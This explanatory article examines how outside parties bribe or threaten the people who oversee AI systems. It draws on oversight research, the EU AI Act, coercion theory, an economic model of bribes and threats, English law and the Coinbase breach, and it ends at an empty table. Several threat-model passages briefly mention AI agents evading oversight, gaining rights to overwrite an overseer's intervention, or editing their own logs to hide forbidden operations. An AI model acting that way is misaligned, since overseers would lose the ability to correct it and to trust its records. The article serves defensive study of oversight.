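# Bribery and coercion of the people who oversee AI systems

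## What human overseers do and how outside pressure reaches them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by people who can change what it does. A hospital or social media company that uses AI usually gives someone the power to correct the system's outputs, refuse to approve them or halt the system, and European Union law will soon require this for many uses. Researchers have mostly studied whether overseers notice errors or simply agree with the machine. But an overseer who has been bribed or threatened may notice an error and let it through anyway.

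*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically one with authority to influence its operations or effects. A human overseer is therefore a person with the job and the authority to watch an AI system and to correct, stop or approve what it does. The outside party is whoever applies the pressure. It can be a criminal, a company under review, a state, an AI system, or the overseer's own employer, which is "outside" only in relation to the overseer's duty. A bribe is a benefit offered on condition that the overseer breaks a duty. A threat is a warning that the overseer will be harmed for doing the duty, so refusing to comply leaves the overseer worse off than before the approach. Either can lead to record alteration, which means changing, deleting or fabricating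 records of what the AI system or the overseer did.

Researchers have measured very little of the bribery and coercion of people who oversee AI. Most of the evidence on what protects an overseer comes from related jobs, such as auditing, public office, content moderation and customer support.

### Three overseers

The best documented case is in an eye clinic. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that photographs the retina and an AI system that suggests a diagnosis, such as diabetic retinopathy, and a treatment. The doctor looks at the images and any explanation the software provides, talks to the patient, and accepts or rejects the suggestion. A firm that sells the recommended treatment would gain if the doctor stopped rejecting that treatment.

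A moderator at a social media company reviews some of the posts that the company's software removes automatically, and either confirms the removal or puts the post back. Each decision is small, but it may matter a great deal to the person who wrote the post and to that person's enemies.

An evaluator who tests a new AI model before its release may have no way to stop the model directly. The evaluator's only influence is through a report. If the report describes a dangerous capability, the developer may delay the model or add restrictions, so the developer has a large financial stake in what the evaluator writes.

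The daily work is often fast and dull. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers in twenty minutes, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The exercise did not concern corruption, but a person who decides every fifteen seconds leaves hardly any trace of their reasoning, so an approval given for a bribe looks much like one given in haste.

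### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties according to risk. For high-risk systems, it divides oversight duties between the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it.

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine recommends), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The extent of oversight required depends on the system's risks,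 its autonomy and the setting. For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

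Neither article mentions bribes, threats or an overseer's conflicts of interest. One could stretch "necessary support" to include protecting an overseer from a threat, but the wording doesn't require a deployer to read it that way.

As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the Official Journal of the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use (the Act's Annex III) and 2 August 2028 for those that count as high-risk because they belong to a regulated product (Annex I). The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the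 same dates. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The law also covers the three overseers unevenly. The retinal scanner would normally fall under the product rules, and so under the 2028 date. Ordinary content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and general-purpose AI models are covered in a separate chapter from Articles 14 and 26. Protection for the moderator and the evaluator therefore depends mostly on what their employers choose to do.

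### Four conditions for effective oversight

An organisation can satisfy every line of Article 14 and still have an overseer who achieves nothing. Sterz and colleagues try to pin down what effectiveness would consist in. They start from the purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it, and if the person can perform that action, knows about it, and wants to do it. This gives four conditions:

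- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. It fails when the stop button is broken.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help. It fails when a warning leaves the overseer only seconds to work out what has gone wrong.
- Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. It fails when watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
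- Fitting intentions are the will to do the job as it is meant to be done. They fail when a racist who oversees a university admissions system marks down highly ranked applicants of colour.

All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each an overseer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot needs a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough for the overseer to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for how the risk turns out. On their account, an effective overseer is morally responsible in this way and also has fitting intentions.

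Their examples of lost self-control are mostly states of body and mind, such as severe lack of sleep, intoxication or a seizure. Ditz and colleagues extend the idea to threats, arguing that a threatened overseer's actions are "steered by another agent". They say a threat undermines self-control, while a bribe undermines fitting intentions by replacing the goals of the job with money or some other private interest. The two papers share two authors, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, so their agreement on the four conditions is not independent confirmation of them.

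Sterz and colleagues compared the conditions with a near-final text of the AI Act and found three of the conditions in some form. The powers to override and to stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the provisions on understanding correspond to epistemic access. The Act has little direct equivalent for fitting intentions, because it regulates what people do, not why they do it. Sterz and colleagues add that the Act's heavy penalties strongly encourage compliance, which is fair as far as companies go. But the penalties apply to "operators", the organisations that supply or use the system, and not to an employee who takes money to approve a bad output. Ordinary criminal and employment law has to deal with that employee.

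### The threat model

*Secure Human Oversight of AI*, five of whose seven authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats oversight as a security engineering problem. It starts from the premise that an overseer with the power to stop an AI system also gives attackers a new way to attack it. The likely attackers it names are criminals seeking a ransom, foreign governments targeting critical infrastructure, and AI agents trying to evade oversight.

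Ditz and colleagues use threat modelling, a routine procedure for software. The analyst draws the system, marks where somebody could get in, works through a checklist of threats, picks countermeasures, and looks for gaps. Ditz and colleagues treat the whole oversight arrangement like an IT application and draw it as a data-flow diagram, in which arrows show who sends what to whom.

In the diagram, the AI system sends the overseers data about its operation, and they send back interventions, such as a correction or a command to shut down. A separate oversight IT system helps them make sense of that data. Users exchange inputs and outputs with the AI system and can also report problems directly to the overseers. Superiors, such as management, send the overseers instructions and receive reports from them. An external advisory board supplies guidelines.

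Five privilege boundaries separate these parties, each marking a change in the rights to act within the system. One separates users from the AI system. The other four separate the overseers from the users, the AI system, the superiors and the advisory board. Ditz and colleagues count the right to intervene as a privilege, so overseers rank above the AI system and superiors rank above overseers. The advisory board has no rights inside the system.

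A conventional attacker has to cross one of these lines, for example by stealing a password. An outside party who bribes or threatens an overseer does not, because the overseer already has a valid login. The diagram also has no arrow for a phone call to the overseer's home. Pressure from the employer, however, can follow the arrow for work instructions. In the eye clinic, the doctor's superiors are a chief physician and a business director, who may be the same person if the clinic is small. If that person tells the doctor to stop overruling the scanner, the instruction travels along a channel that is legitimate in the model.

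Ditz and colleagues use STRIDE for the checklist, an established scheme named after the initials of six types of threat. They ask which of these assets each type endangers: the overseers' login credentials, the users' data, the usual security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the four conditions of effective oversight.

| Threat type | Meaning | Example in human oversight | Main assets at risk |
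|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acting under a false identity | An attacker logs in with an overseer's stolen credentials | Credentials, confidentiality, self-control |
| Tampering | Maliciously modifying a system | Someone corrupts the data used to train the AI system | Integrity, epistemic access |
| Repudiation | Performing prohibited operations, often where tracking is weak | A bribed or threatened overseer breaks the rules and edits the log | Confidentiality, integrity, self-control, fitting intentions |
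| Information disclosure | Reading data without permission | Someone intercepts what the AI system sends to the overseer | Confidentiality, credentials, user data |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of requests knocks out the overseer's software | Availability, epistemic access, causal power |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights above one's own | The AI system gains enough rights to overwrite the overseer's intervention | Causal power |

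### Why bribery and coercion count as repudiation

Repudiation seems at first an odd heading for bribery. In computer security, the word refers to a user's ability to do something and later credibly deny it because no reliable record exists. Ditz and colleagues use it somewhat more broadly, for prohibited operations that take advantage of weak tracking.

An overseer who is bribed or coerced may perform an operation that their duty forbids, such as releasing patient data or changing a stored result. No technical barrier prevents this, because the overseer already has the necessary access rights. If those rights extend to the log files, the overseer can then change or delete the entries that would reveal the operation, so a later reviewer finds nothing wrong. Ditz and colleagues see the same danger in an AI system that carries out forbidden operations and can write to its own logs.

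The classification is useful because it directs a defender's attention to the log and to who can edit it, but it covers only part of the problem. A moderator who restores a post for money does not need to falsify anything, because the log accurately records an action that moderators are allowed to take. Much of oversight consists of judgement calls like this one, where even a perfect record would not show why the overseer made the decision.

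In the eye clinic example, Ditz and colleagues illustrate repudiation with a patient who tampers with the computer in the consulting room, so their paper contains no worked case of a doctor who is bribed or threatened. It does describe a conflict of interest that can arise without an outside party. The doctor both uses the AI system's suggestions and oversees them, so careful oversight could expose the doctor's own mistake. To address this conflict, Ditz and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight, with power spread over different parties.

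### The safeguards that Ditz and colleagues propose

Ditz and colleagues list training, red teaming and transparency as defences against repudiation. They rely mostly on training, under which they include several measures that are really organisational. Overseers should learn to recognise undue influence and to keep working properly under stress. They should have a protocol for escalating attempted coercion and a secure whistleblowing channel. The organisation should define conflicts of interest and require their disclosure.

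Some of these measures look more promising against threats than against bribes. A threatened overseer probably wants help and can use a protocol to find it, while a bribed overseer knows what is going on and has a reason to keep quiet. The research that Ditz and colleagues cite in support of training concerns social engineering, which means deceiving people into handing over access. Training in how to spot deception does little for an overseer who knowingly takes a bribe.

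In red teaming, an independent group plays the attacker and looks for weaknesses. Ditz and colleagues describe it as a test of IT systems and do not discuss whether it should include staged bribes or threats. They use "transparency" to mean access to information about the system's components, training data and development, which makes attacks easier to detect and audits easier to carry out. Transparency is valuable against a poisoned model, but it is hard to see how it would expose a doctor who has taken money. Record alteration is central to their account of bribery, yet none of the three measures prevents an overseer with the right permissions from editing the log.

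The paper is a conceptual analysis. Ditz and colleagues call their list of countermeasures a "minimal set" but don't test any of them, and they ask for future research on whether common safeguards work for human oversight at all. They leave it to whoever applies the model to a real system to estimate how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do.

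## How a threat differs from a bribe in its effect on oversight

Anyone protecting an overseer needs to distinguish bribery from coercion, though Ditz and colleagues put them under one heading. An overseer who refuses a bribe loses nothing, while one who resists a threat may be fired or injured. This difference affects which overseers will ask for help, how much the outside party has to spend to apply pressure, and how much blame an overseer deserves for giving in. Philosophers have worked on the distinction for decades, and economists have modelled it for politicians and judges. Their work applies to AI overseers by analogy.

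### The baseline test

Modern discussion of coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his account. A coercer who wants to stop someone from doing something tells them that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than holding back. The target believes this and holds back, partly to avoid the consequence. If the target defies the threat, Nozick counts it only as attempted coercion. Defenders should care about failed attempts too, because an overseer who resists a threat and reports it gives them valuable warning.

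A bribe has much the same logical form as a threat. A vendor who pays a doctor only for accepting the scanner's suggestions also attaches a consequence, no payment, to rejecting them. To tell offers from threats, philosophers compare the proposal with a baseline, roughly the situation the overseer would be in without it. They take whichever outcome the overseer likes less, that of complying or that of refusing, and check whether it is worse than the baseline.

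A doctor who turns down the vendor's money simply goes without it, as doctors normally do, so the proposal is an offer. If the vendor instead promises to spread rumours about a doctor who keeps rejecting the treatment, the proposal is a threat, because refusal brings an attack the doctor would not otherwise face. Philosophers call proposals that combine money for compliance with harm for refusal "throffers". These count as threats under the test, because refusing still leaves the person worse off than before.

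Choosing the baseline is difficult. Nozick called it the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which conflates what usually happens with what ought to happen. Kiener's *Coercion* separates these into a statistical and a moral baseline. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. This is an offer by the statistical baseline but a threat by the moral one. Nozick resolved the conflict by using whichever baseline the target prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

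Suppose a clinic manager has cut the bonus of every doctor who overrules the AI scanner, and tells one of them that this year's bonus is safe if the overrides stop. That is a reward compared with the clinic's usual practice. The defender should instead compare it with the moral baseline, meaning how the doctor ought to be treated, because otherwise an employer could turn threats into offers just by making retaliation routine.

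Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the starting point for current work, defines coercion partly in moral terms. Under his two-part test, the coercer must threaten to leave the person worse off than they ought to be, often by violating a right, and the person must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Whether the second condition is met depends on what the coercer demands. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but they could reasonably refuse to commit murder. By the same reasoning, a threat that excuses a moderator for restoring one abusive post might not excuse an evaluator for hiding a dangerous capability.

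According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer held that the right baseline depends on what is at issue in the particular claim.

### Job offers, hints of dismissal and blackmail

If a developer offers a well-paid job to the evaluator testing its model, the evaluator can decline and keep the present job, so this is an offer rather than a threat. It is a bribe if it depends on a lenient report. Some philosophers think that offers can also coerce. David Zimmerman argued that they do when the person making the offer is also blocking better alternatives, as the developer would be if it had persuaded other firms not to hire the evaluator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that any coercion in such cases lies in the blocking. That seems right, and an investigator can check whether the developer blocked other jobs.

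Joel Feinberg described a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg called the offer coercive even though the millionaire did nothing to cause her situation. A moderator with a sick child and no savings could be in a similar position when someone offers money for a decision. The baseline test still classes the money as a bribe, but an employer who relies on that test alone will miss that the moderator may feel as trapped as someone under threat and may need financial help more than instruction on integrity.

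A threat of dismissal is harder to classify, because employers are entitled to dismiss people for some reasons and not for others. Kiener contrasts an employer who tells a worker to do the job or be fired with one who demands sex on the same terms. In the doctor's case, an employer who said "look at every image before you sign, or I will fire you" would be enforcing oversight, while one who said "stop overruling the scanner, or I will fire you" would be undermining it.

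Real managers are rarely so explicit. They are more likely to mention that the overrides are slowing the clinic down and that the doctor's contract ends in March. A hint is enough if the doctor understands it, and people whose power and wishes are well known from past conduct can often get their way with few open threats. Whether this hint is a threat depends on whether the overrides were medically justified, since a clinic may reasonably part with a doctor who keeps rejecting good advice. Someone other than the manager therefore has to examine the overrides.

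The third case is bribery that turns into blackmail. A moderator took money to restore a post. The payer now wants another post restored and promises to tell the employer about the first payment if the moderator refuses. This is a threat by the statistical baseline, because the moderator expected the payment to stay secret. Whether it is a threat by the moral baseline is less clear, because nobody is entitled to have a bribe kept quiet and reporting one is proper. Kiener describes a case with the same structure, in which someone threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Some theorists class this kind of proposal as illegitimate because the threatened act, though proper in itself, has no proper connection to the demand.

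The first payment undermined the moderator's intention to do the job properly, whereas the blackmail undermines their self-control. The corruption can continue long after the moderator wants it to stop, and the blackmailer's hold grows stronger the more severely the employer treats a confession.

### A model in which the outside party can do both

Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials a choice of "plata o plomo", Spanish for "silver or lead". *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models this choice mathematically. Economists had mostly studied political influence through payments, and the model adds punishments, such as violence, lawsuits or smear campaigns.

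An official earns a wage w. Yielding to the outside party brings a bribe b and has a cost c, which could be guilt, the trouble of keeping the deal secret, or the risk of getting caught. Refusing brings a harm p. The official therefore yields when

w + b − c ≥ w − p, or more simply, b ≥ c − p.

The official's wage does not affect the size of the bribe needed, because in this basic version the official keeps it either way. Each unit of threatened harm reduces the bribe the outside party must pay by one unit. An investigator who finds that an overseer accepted a trivial sum therefore cannot conclude that the pressure was trivial.

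Some officials cannot accept the outside party's offer. A superior or a journalist may be watching, or there may be a technical obstacle, and a few officials are incorruptible. The model uses γ (gamma) for the probability that the official can accept, and the outside party does not know in advance whether they can. An official who cannot accept is punished.

This matters because bribes and threats cost money in opposite circumstances. The outside party pays a bribe only when the official accepts, and has to carry out a threat only when the official refuses. If the decision is worth π to the outside party, its expected profit is

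γ × (π − cost of the bribe) − (1 − γ) × (cost of the punishment).

Suppose c is 10, and delivering a bribe of size b or a punishment of size p costs b²/2 or p²/2, respectively. With bribes alone, the outside party has to offer 10, which costs it 50, so bribery is worthwhile only if the decision is worth at least 50 to it. This doesn't depend on γ, because a refused bribe costs nothing.

When threats are possible, the outside party looks for the cheapest combination of a bribe b and a threat p that adds up to 10. Under these assumptions, the best threat is 10γ, the best bribe is 10(1 − γ), and the decision has to be worth at least 50(1 − γ).

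| Situation | Bribe | Threatened harm | Value at which pressure starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only, any γ | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Both, γ = 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 45 |
| Both, γ = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Both, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

At γ = 0.5, for example, the outside party spends 12.5 whether or not the official gives in. It gets its decision half the time, so it breaks even on a decision worth 25. At γ = 0.9, officials nearly always give in, so threats cost almost nothing and the outside party can profit from targeting decisions worth only 5, a tenth of the original 50.

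Expecting an overseer to refuse therefore helps protect against threats. As refusal becomes more likely, the outside party makes smaller threats and tries to influence fewer decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in discussing blame, makes the related point that coercion becomes less worthwhile if the coercer expects the victim not to yield.

Refusing to give in to threats protects overseers as a group, but the individual who refuses still suffers the harm. Rather than ask individuals to be brave, an organisation can lower γ by ensuring that no one person can deliver the decision alone. The outside party has to know this beforehand, or it will make the threat anyway.

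The same arithmetic shows a drawback of heavier penalties. If a penalty for yielding doubles c to 20, then at γ = 0.5 the break-even value rises from 25 to 100, which leaves far fewer decisions worth attacking. But the threatened harm also doubles, from 5 to 10, for every overseer the outside party still finds worth threatening.

### When a threat is believable

The 2006 model assumes that officials believe the threat. This is questionable in a single encounter, because once the official has refused, carrying out the punishment only leaves the outside party worse off. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, explain why the party may punish anyway. One long-lived party approaches a series of targets in turn, and each target can see what happened to the earlier ones. The targets don't know whether the party is "tough" and always punishes,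 or "weak" and would rather not. A weak party punishes early refusals so that later targets think it is tough.

In a numerical example with ten targets, the party making the threats would certainly punish a refusal by any of the first six. With the remaining four, its threats become less reliable and it has to pay more. A reputation for toughness can be profitable even with only two targets and a very small initial suspicion that the party is tough.

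This suggests that outside parties who expect to deal with many overseers are a greater worry for oversight than someone with a single grievance. A state or gang that wants posts restored month after month has a reason to hurt one moderator as an example to the rest. The model also allows the outside party to demand money from the target on top of the favour, rather than pay for it, if the threatened harm is worse for the target than yielding. This is ordinary extortion, and it presumably happens to some blackmailed bribe-takers.

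### Threats drive people out of the job

In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC told 463 of 1,098 city mayors to resign. Two months later 222 of them had resigned and two mayors were dead, according to the press report that Dal Bó and colleagues cite. A former guerrilla called the tactic "tremendously cheap and efficient". Nearly half the threatened mayors resigned after very little actual violence, as one would expect if threats use the most resources when people defy them. The case doesn't fit the model perfectly, because in the model a punishment follows every refusal. More than half of the mayors had not resigned, and FARC evidently did not punish most of them in those two months.

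The model also predicts that threats do slower damage by discouraging able people from becoming officials. When only bribes are possible, the bribe just compensates the official for yielding, so the job is still worth its wage. Once threats are possible, the job is worth the wage minus the threatened harm (w − p), whether or not the official gives in. People apply only if the job is worth at least what they could earn elsewhere, and the recruiter takes the most able applicant. If a post pays 100 and comes with a threat of harm worth 9, anyone who could earn more than 91 elsewhere won't apply. Less able officials may then enforce the law weakly, which makes threats even easier to carry out.

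Dal Bó and colleagues doubt that raising officials' pay is a cost-effective defence against violence, since the necessary wages could be very large. When Colombian court employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests, armoured cars and metal detectors instead of more money. Dal Bó and colleagues would rather limit the opportunities for pressure, for example by reducing how much a single official can give away, because below a certain value a decision is no longer worth trying to influence.

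### Legal immunity can help or hurt

A company under review may also threaten to bury an official in litigation, and legal immunity is one defence. To study it, Dal Bó and colleagues add a measure of how well the courts work, θ (theta). It stands both for the share of bribe-takers whom the courts catch and for the share of politically motivated accusations that they throw out. Immunity, i, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and it weakens true and false accusations alike. An official who takes the bribe can expect

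(w + b)[1 − θ(1 − i)] − m,

where m is the moral cost, and an official who refuses can expect

w − (1 − i)(1 − θ)p.

Suppose, for illustration, that the wage is 100, the moral cost is 10, and the harm from a false accusation is 20. If the courts catch a tenth of bribe-takers, giving the official complete immunity raises the necessary bribe from about 2 to 10, but if they catch half, it lowers the bribe from 100 to 10. With these numbers, complete immunity raises the necessary bribe only where the courts catch fewer than about 15% of bribe-takers.

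More generally, immunity reduces corruption where courts are weak and increases it where they are good. With good courts, it also attracts abler officials because outside parties rely less on threats, so a country can have both better politicians and more corruption.

Salaried overseers seldom have immunity in this sense. The closest equivalent is an employer's promise to pay an overseer's legal costs if someone sues them over an honest decision. The employer can do this without protecting anyone who takes a bribe, which avoids a trade-off created by the model's use of a single measure of immunity.

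### Where a model of politicians may not fit overseers

The model's most serious gap is that its official can only yield or take the punishment. An overseer may also be able to report the threat, pass the case to a colleague, or get police protection. Each of these could make the threat less effective or leave the person making it worse off.

The model also assumes that a small threat takes almost no money or effort, which is why an active outside party always uses at least some threat. This is plausible for a mayor, whose name and workplace are public. An outsider who wants to threaten an anonymous moderator must first identify them, which may not be worth the effort for a minor decision. The overseer's employer already knows where the overseer works and controls their salary, so it can make threats more easily than an outsider can.

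The prediction about able people depends on safer jobs being available. Dal Bó and colleagues simplify the idea that public jobs are more exposed to bribes and threats by assuming that only public jobs are exposed. An evaluator may face the same pressure at another AI company, and would then have less reason to leave.

The model puts harm, money and guilt on a single scale, so a large enough bribe can make up for any harm or guilt. Someone whose child is in danger may not reason this way. The paper supports its assumptions with examples from politics but doesn't test its predictions on data. Its results are best used to work out the direction of a safeguard's effect, not its size.

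### How responsible the overseer is

Sterz and colleagues require power, knowledge and self-control for moral responsibility. A bribed overseer usually has all three, and so is fully responsible. Whether a threatened overseer is responsible depends on self-control. If self-control only means being able to choose an action and carry it out, many threatened people still have it. A doctor who fears losing their job can still click "reject", even if they may be fired for it.

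The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes excuses from justifications. A threat excuses an act when it causes a total breakdown of the will, so that the person could not do otherwise. But many people respond to threats deliberately and rationally. If they deserve less blame, it is usually because giving in was permissible in the circumstances. Whether it was permissible depends on what was at stake on each side. Kiener points out that a threat to break someone's windows does not reduce the blame for a killing.

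So saying that threats attack self-control is a simplification, but a useful one, because it leads a defender to remove the danger instead of trying to improve the overseer's character. The table compares typical cases, and its entries on reporting, traces and remedies are inferences from the two mechanisms, since nobody has measured them for AI overseers.

| | Bribe | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of oversight that fails | Fitting intentions | Self-control, at least in part |
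| Who gains | The outside party and usually the overseer | The outside party only |
| Who wants to report it | Colleagues or rivals; seldom the overseer | Often the overseer, if reporting is safe |
| Traces that may remain | Payments, gifts, a new job, decisions that favour one party | Messages or calls, a sudden change in decisions, signs of fear |
| Overseer's responsibility | Normally full | Reduced, depending on the threat and on what the overseer approved |
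| Remedies likely to fail | Hotlines that wait for the overseer to come forward | Higher pay, checks on the overseer's finances, heavier penalties |

Heavier penalties appear in the last row because of their effect on an overseer who has already given in once. In the model, a penalty helps by making people less willing to yield. But an overseer who has already approved something under threat will weigh the same penalty before telling anyone. If coming forward means dismissal or prosecution, staying silent is safer, and the outside party can threaten the overseer again.

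### Bribery and duress in English law

Criminal law treats a bribed overseer very differently from a threatened one, as English law shows. The UK Bribery Act 2010 covers private employees as well as public officials. Section 2 makes it a crime to request, agree to receive or accept a "financial or other advantage" for performing a function improperly, if the person performing it is expected to act in good faith or impartially, or is in a position of trust. That should include most overseers, even a moderator at a private company. The advantage need not be cash, and lawyers have suggested that it could be a job offer. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison and an unlimited fine.

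Offering the bribe is a crime too. A company can also be guilty of failing to prevent bribery by people acting on its behalf, unless it had adequate procedures in place. This gives the vendor a reason to stop its agent from paying the doctor, but it gives the doctor's own employer little reason to stop doctors from accepting.

A threatened overseer who commits a crime may plead duress, but the defence is narrow. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), the courts have accepted it only for threats to kill or seriously injure the defendant, close family or someone for whom the defendant could reasonably feel responsible. Serious psychological injury does not count. A sober person of reasonable firmness must have been liable to respond the same way, and the crime must be the one the threatener demanded. LawTeacher's *R v Hasan*, updated in March 2026, describes the 2005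 House of Lords ruling behind much of this as still the leading authority.

The threats an overseer is most likely to face, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or exposure, therefore give no defence. Even a threat of violence may not be enough if it is not imminent, because the courts expect people to go to the police when they can. In one case the Crown Prosecution Service cites, the defendant could have gone to them at any time over two and a half years, and the defence failed.

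These rules are hardest on an overseer who has accepted some money. In the worked example with γ = 0.9, the outside party applies nine-tenths of its pressure as a threat and one-tenth as a payment, yet a frightened person who accepts that payment may be guilty of bribery. An overseer who willingly takes a bribe and is later threatened by the payer is in an even worse position, because people who associate with criminals cannot plead duress if they foresaw, or should have foreseen, that those criminals might use threats of violence. Someone who took a gang's money may therefore have no defence, even if the gang later threatens to kill.

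## Working out which overseers and decisions are exposed

In Dal Bó and colleagues' model of bribes and threats, an outside party doesn't try to influence a decision if applying pressure would cost more than the decision is worth. A defender who can't protect every overseer equally can use the same reasoning to choose whom to protect first. A RAND study for a Dutch government research centre did something similar for drug-related corruption at Schiphol airport and the port of Rotterdam. It covered the features that make the two hubs vulnerable, the largest risks, the damage these could do and the policies already in place. The five steps below cover similar topics for AI overseers, but there is no evidence yet on how well the resulting ranking predicts whom outsiders will approach.

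### The assessment in five steps

1. List every decision that an overseer can make alone. The list should include decisions to do nothing, such as leaving an alert unread, and changes to settings, such as the score at which the AI system raises an alert. The access rights in the software are a better guide than job descriptions, which may leave out emergency powers or rights that someone kept from an earlier post.
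2. Estimate what a changed decision is worth to an outsider and, separately, what it would cost the public. An outsider may want the same decision many times, so the estimate should cover everything one overseer could deliver in, say, a year.
3. Note who can also edit the record of the decision, because that person can both do the favour and hide it.
4. Note who is low-paid, outsourced, publicly named or easy to locate. Low pay and outsourcing mainly matter for bribes. A public name or a known address mainly matters for threats, since an outsider has to find someone before threatening them.
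5. Rank the decisions. The two estimates from step 2 come first, and steps 3 and 4 separate decisions that are otherwise close.

Most of the figures will be guesses, so a simple ranking is better than a numerical score, which would look more exact than it is.

### An invented example: the benefits office

Suppose a city's housing benefit office uses an AI system to flag claims that look fraudulent. A flag stops the payments until one of twelve clerks examines the claim. That clerk can clear the flag alone, and the payments then continue until the next yearly review. For a claimant who receives €900 a month, a cleared flag is worth up to €10,800.

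A single dishonest claimant has little to offer a clerk. A fraud ring with 40 invented tenants has much more, because if the system flags them all, clearing the flags is worth €432,000 a year. Whether one clerk can clear them all depends on how the office assigns the work. A clerk who picks claims from a shared queue could do it. If the software assigns flags at random, each clerk gets only three or four of them, worth about €36,000 a year together. Random assignment therefore cuts the value of what any one clerk can sell to a twelfth, even though the clerks' title and powers stay the same.

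A check of the access rights turns up three more decisions. The team leader can raise the score at which the system flags a claim. If this let through 300 fraudulent claims a year, including the ring's 40, the ring would gain no more than it would from a bribed clerk, but the public would lose €3.24 million. An outside firm runs the telephone helpdesk, whose agents can see why the system flagged a claim but can't change anything. A clerk can also leave a flag on an honest claim, which cuts off rent money to someone entitled to it.

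| Decision | Worth to a fraud ring per year | Cost to the public per year | Can the person edit the record? | Personal exposure | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader raises the flagging score | €432,000 | €3.24 million | Yes; the system doesn't keep old settings | Named on the office's website | 1 |
| Clerk clears flags from a shared queue | €432,000 | €432,000 | Yes; the written reason | Low-paid; signs letters to claimants | 2 |
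| Helpdesk agent reveals why the system flagged a claim | Unknown | Unknown | No | Low-paid, outsourced | 3 |
| Clerk leaves a flag on an honest claim | Almost nothing | €10,800 for each household, and perhaps an eviction | Yes; the written reason | Low-paid; signs letters to claimants | 4 |

The team leader's setting ranks first, although a manager who ordered this assessment would probably have had the clerks in mind. It would still rank first if there were only 100 claims instead of the guessed 300. The helpdesk is the hardest to rank, because its agents decide nothing and the value of what they know is unclear. A real case suggests that an assessor should not leave such people at the bottom of the list for long.

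### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

Coinbase is the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States. Its support agents, some of whom worked for outside firms, could look up customers' accounts to help them. In a filing with the US securities regulator, Coinbase (2025) disclosed that an unknown person had emailed on 11 May 2025, demanding money not to publish stolen customer data. The sender had apparently paid several contractors or employees outside the United States to collect the data from systems they used for work. The data included names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories, but not passwords, and the agents had no access to customers' funds.

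SecurityWeek's *Coinbase Rejects $20M Ransom After Rogue Contractors Bribed to Leak Customer Data* reports that, according to Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, the criminals wanted a list of customers they could contact while posing as Coinbase and trick into handing over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction.

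The breach affected more than 69,000 customers. Coinbase first estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. In its next annual report, Coinbase (2026) reported paying $311.2 million in cash during 2025 to reimburse customers and cover direct legal costs.

Weiss and Roberts (2025), in the Fortune article *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, traced part of the theft to Indore, India. TaskUs, a Texas-based outsourcing company, ran a service centre there and in January 2025 had laid off 226 people who worked on the Coinbase contract. One source told them that TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month. Another said the hackers had also approached other outsourcing firms, in some cases successfully.

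Much of the rest is in dispute. Coinbase customers are suing TaskUs in New York, and *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes their amended complaint and the company's reply.

| Question | What Coinbase disclosed | What the plaintiffs allege | What TaskUs answers |
|---|---|---|---|
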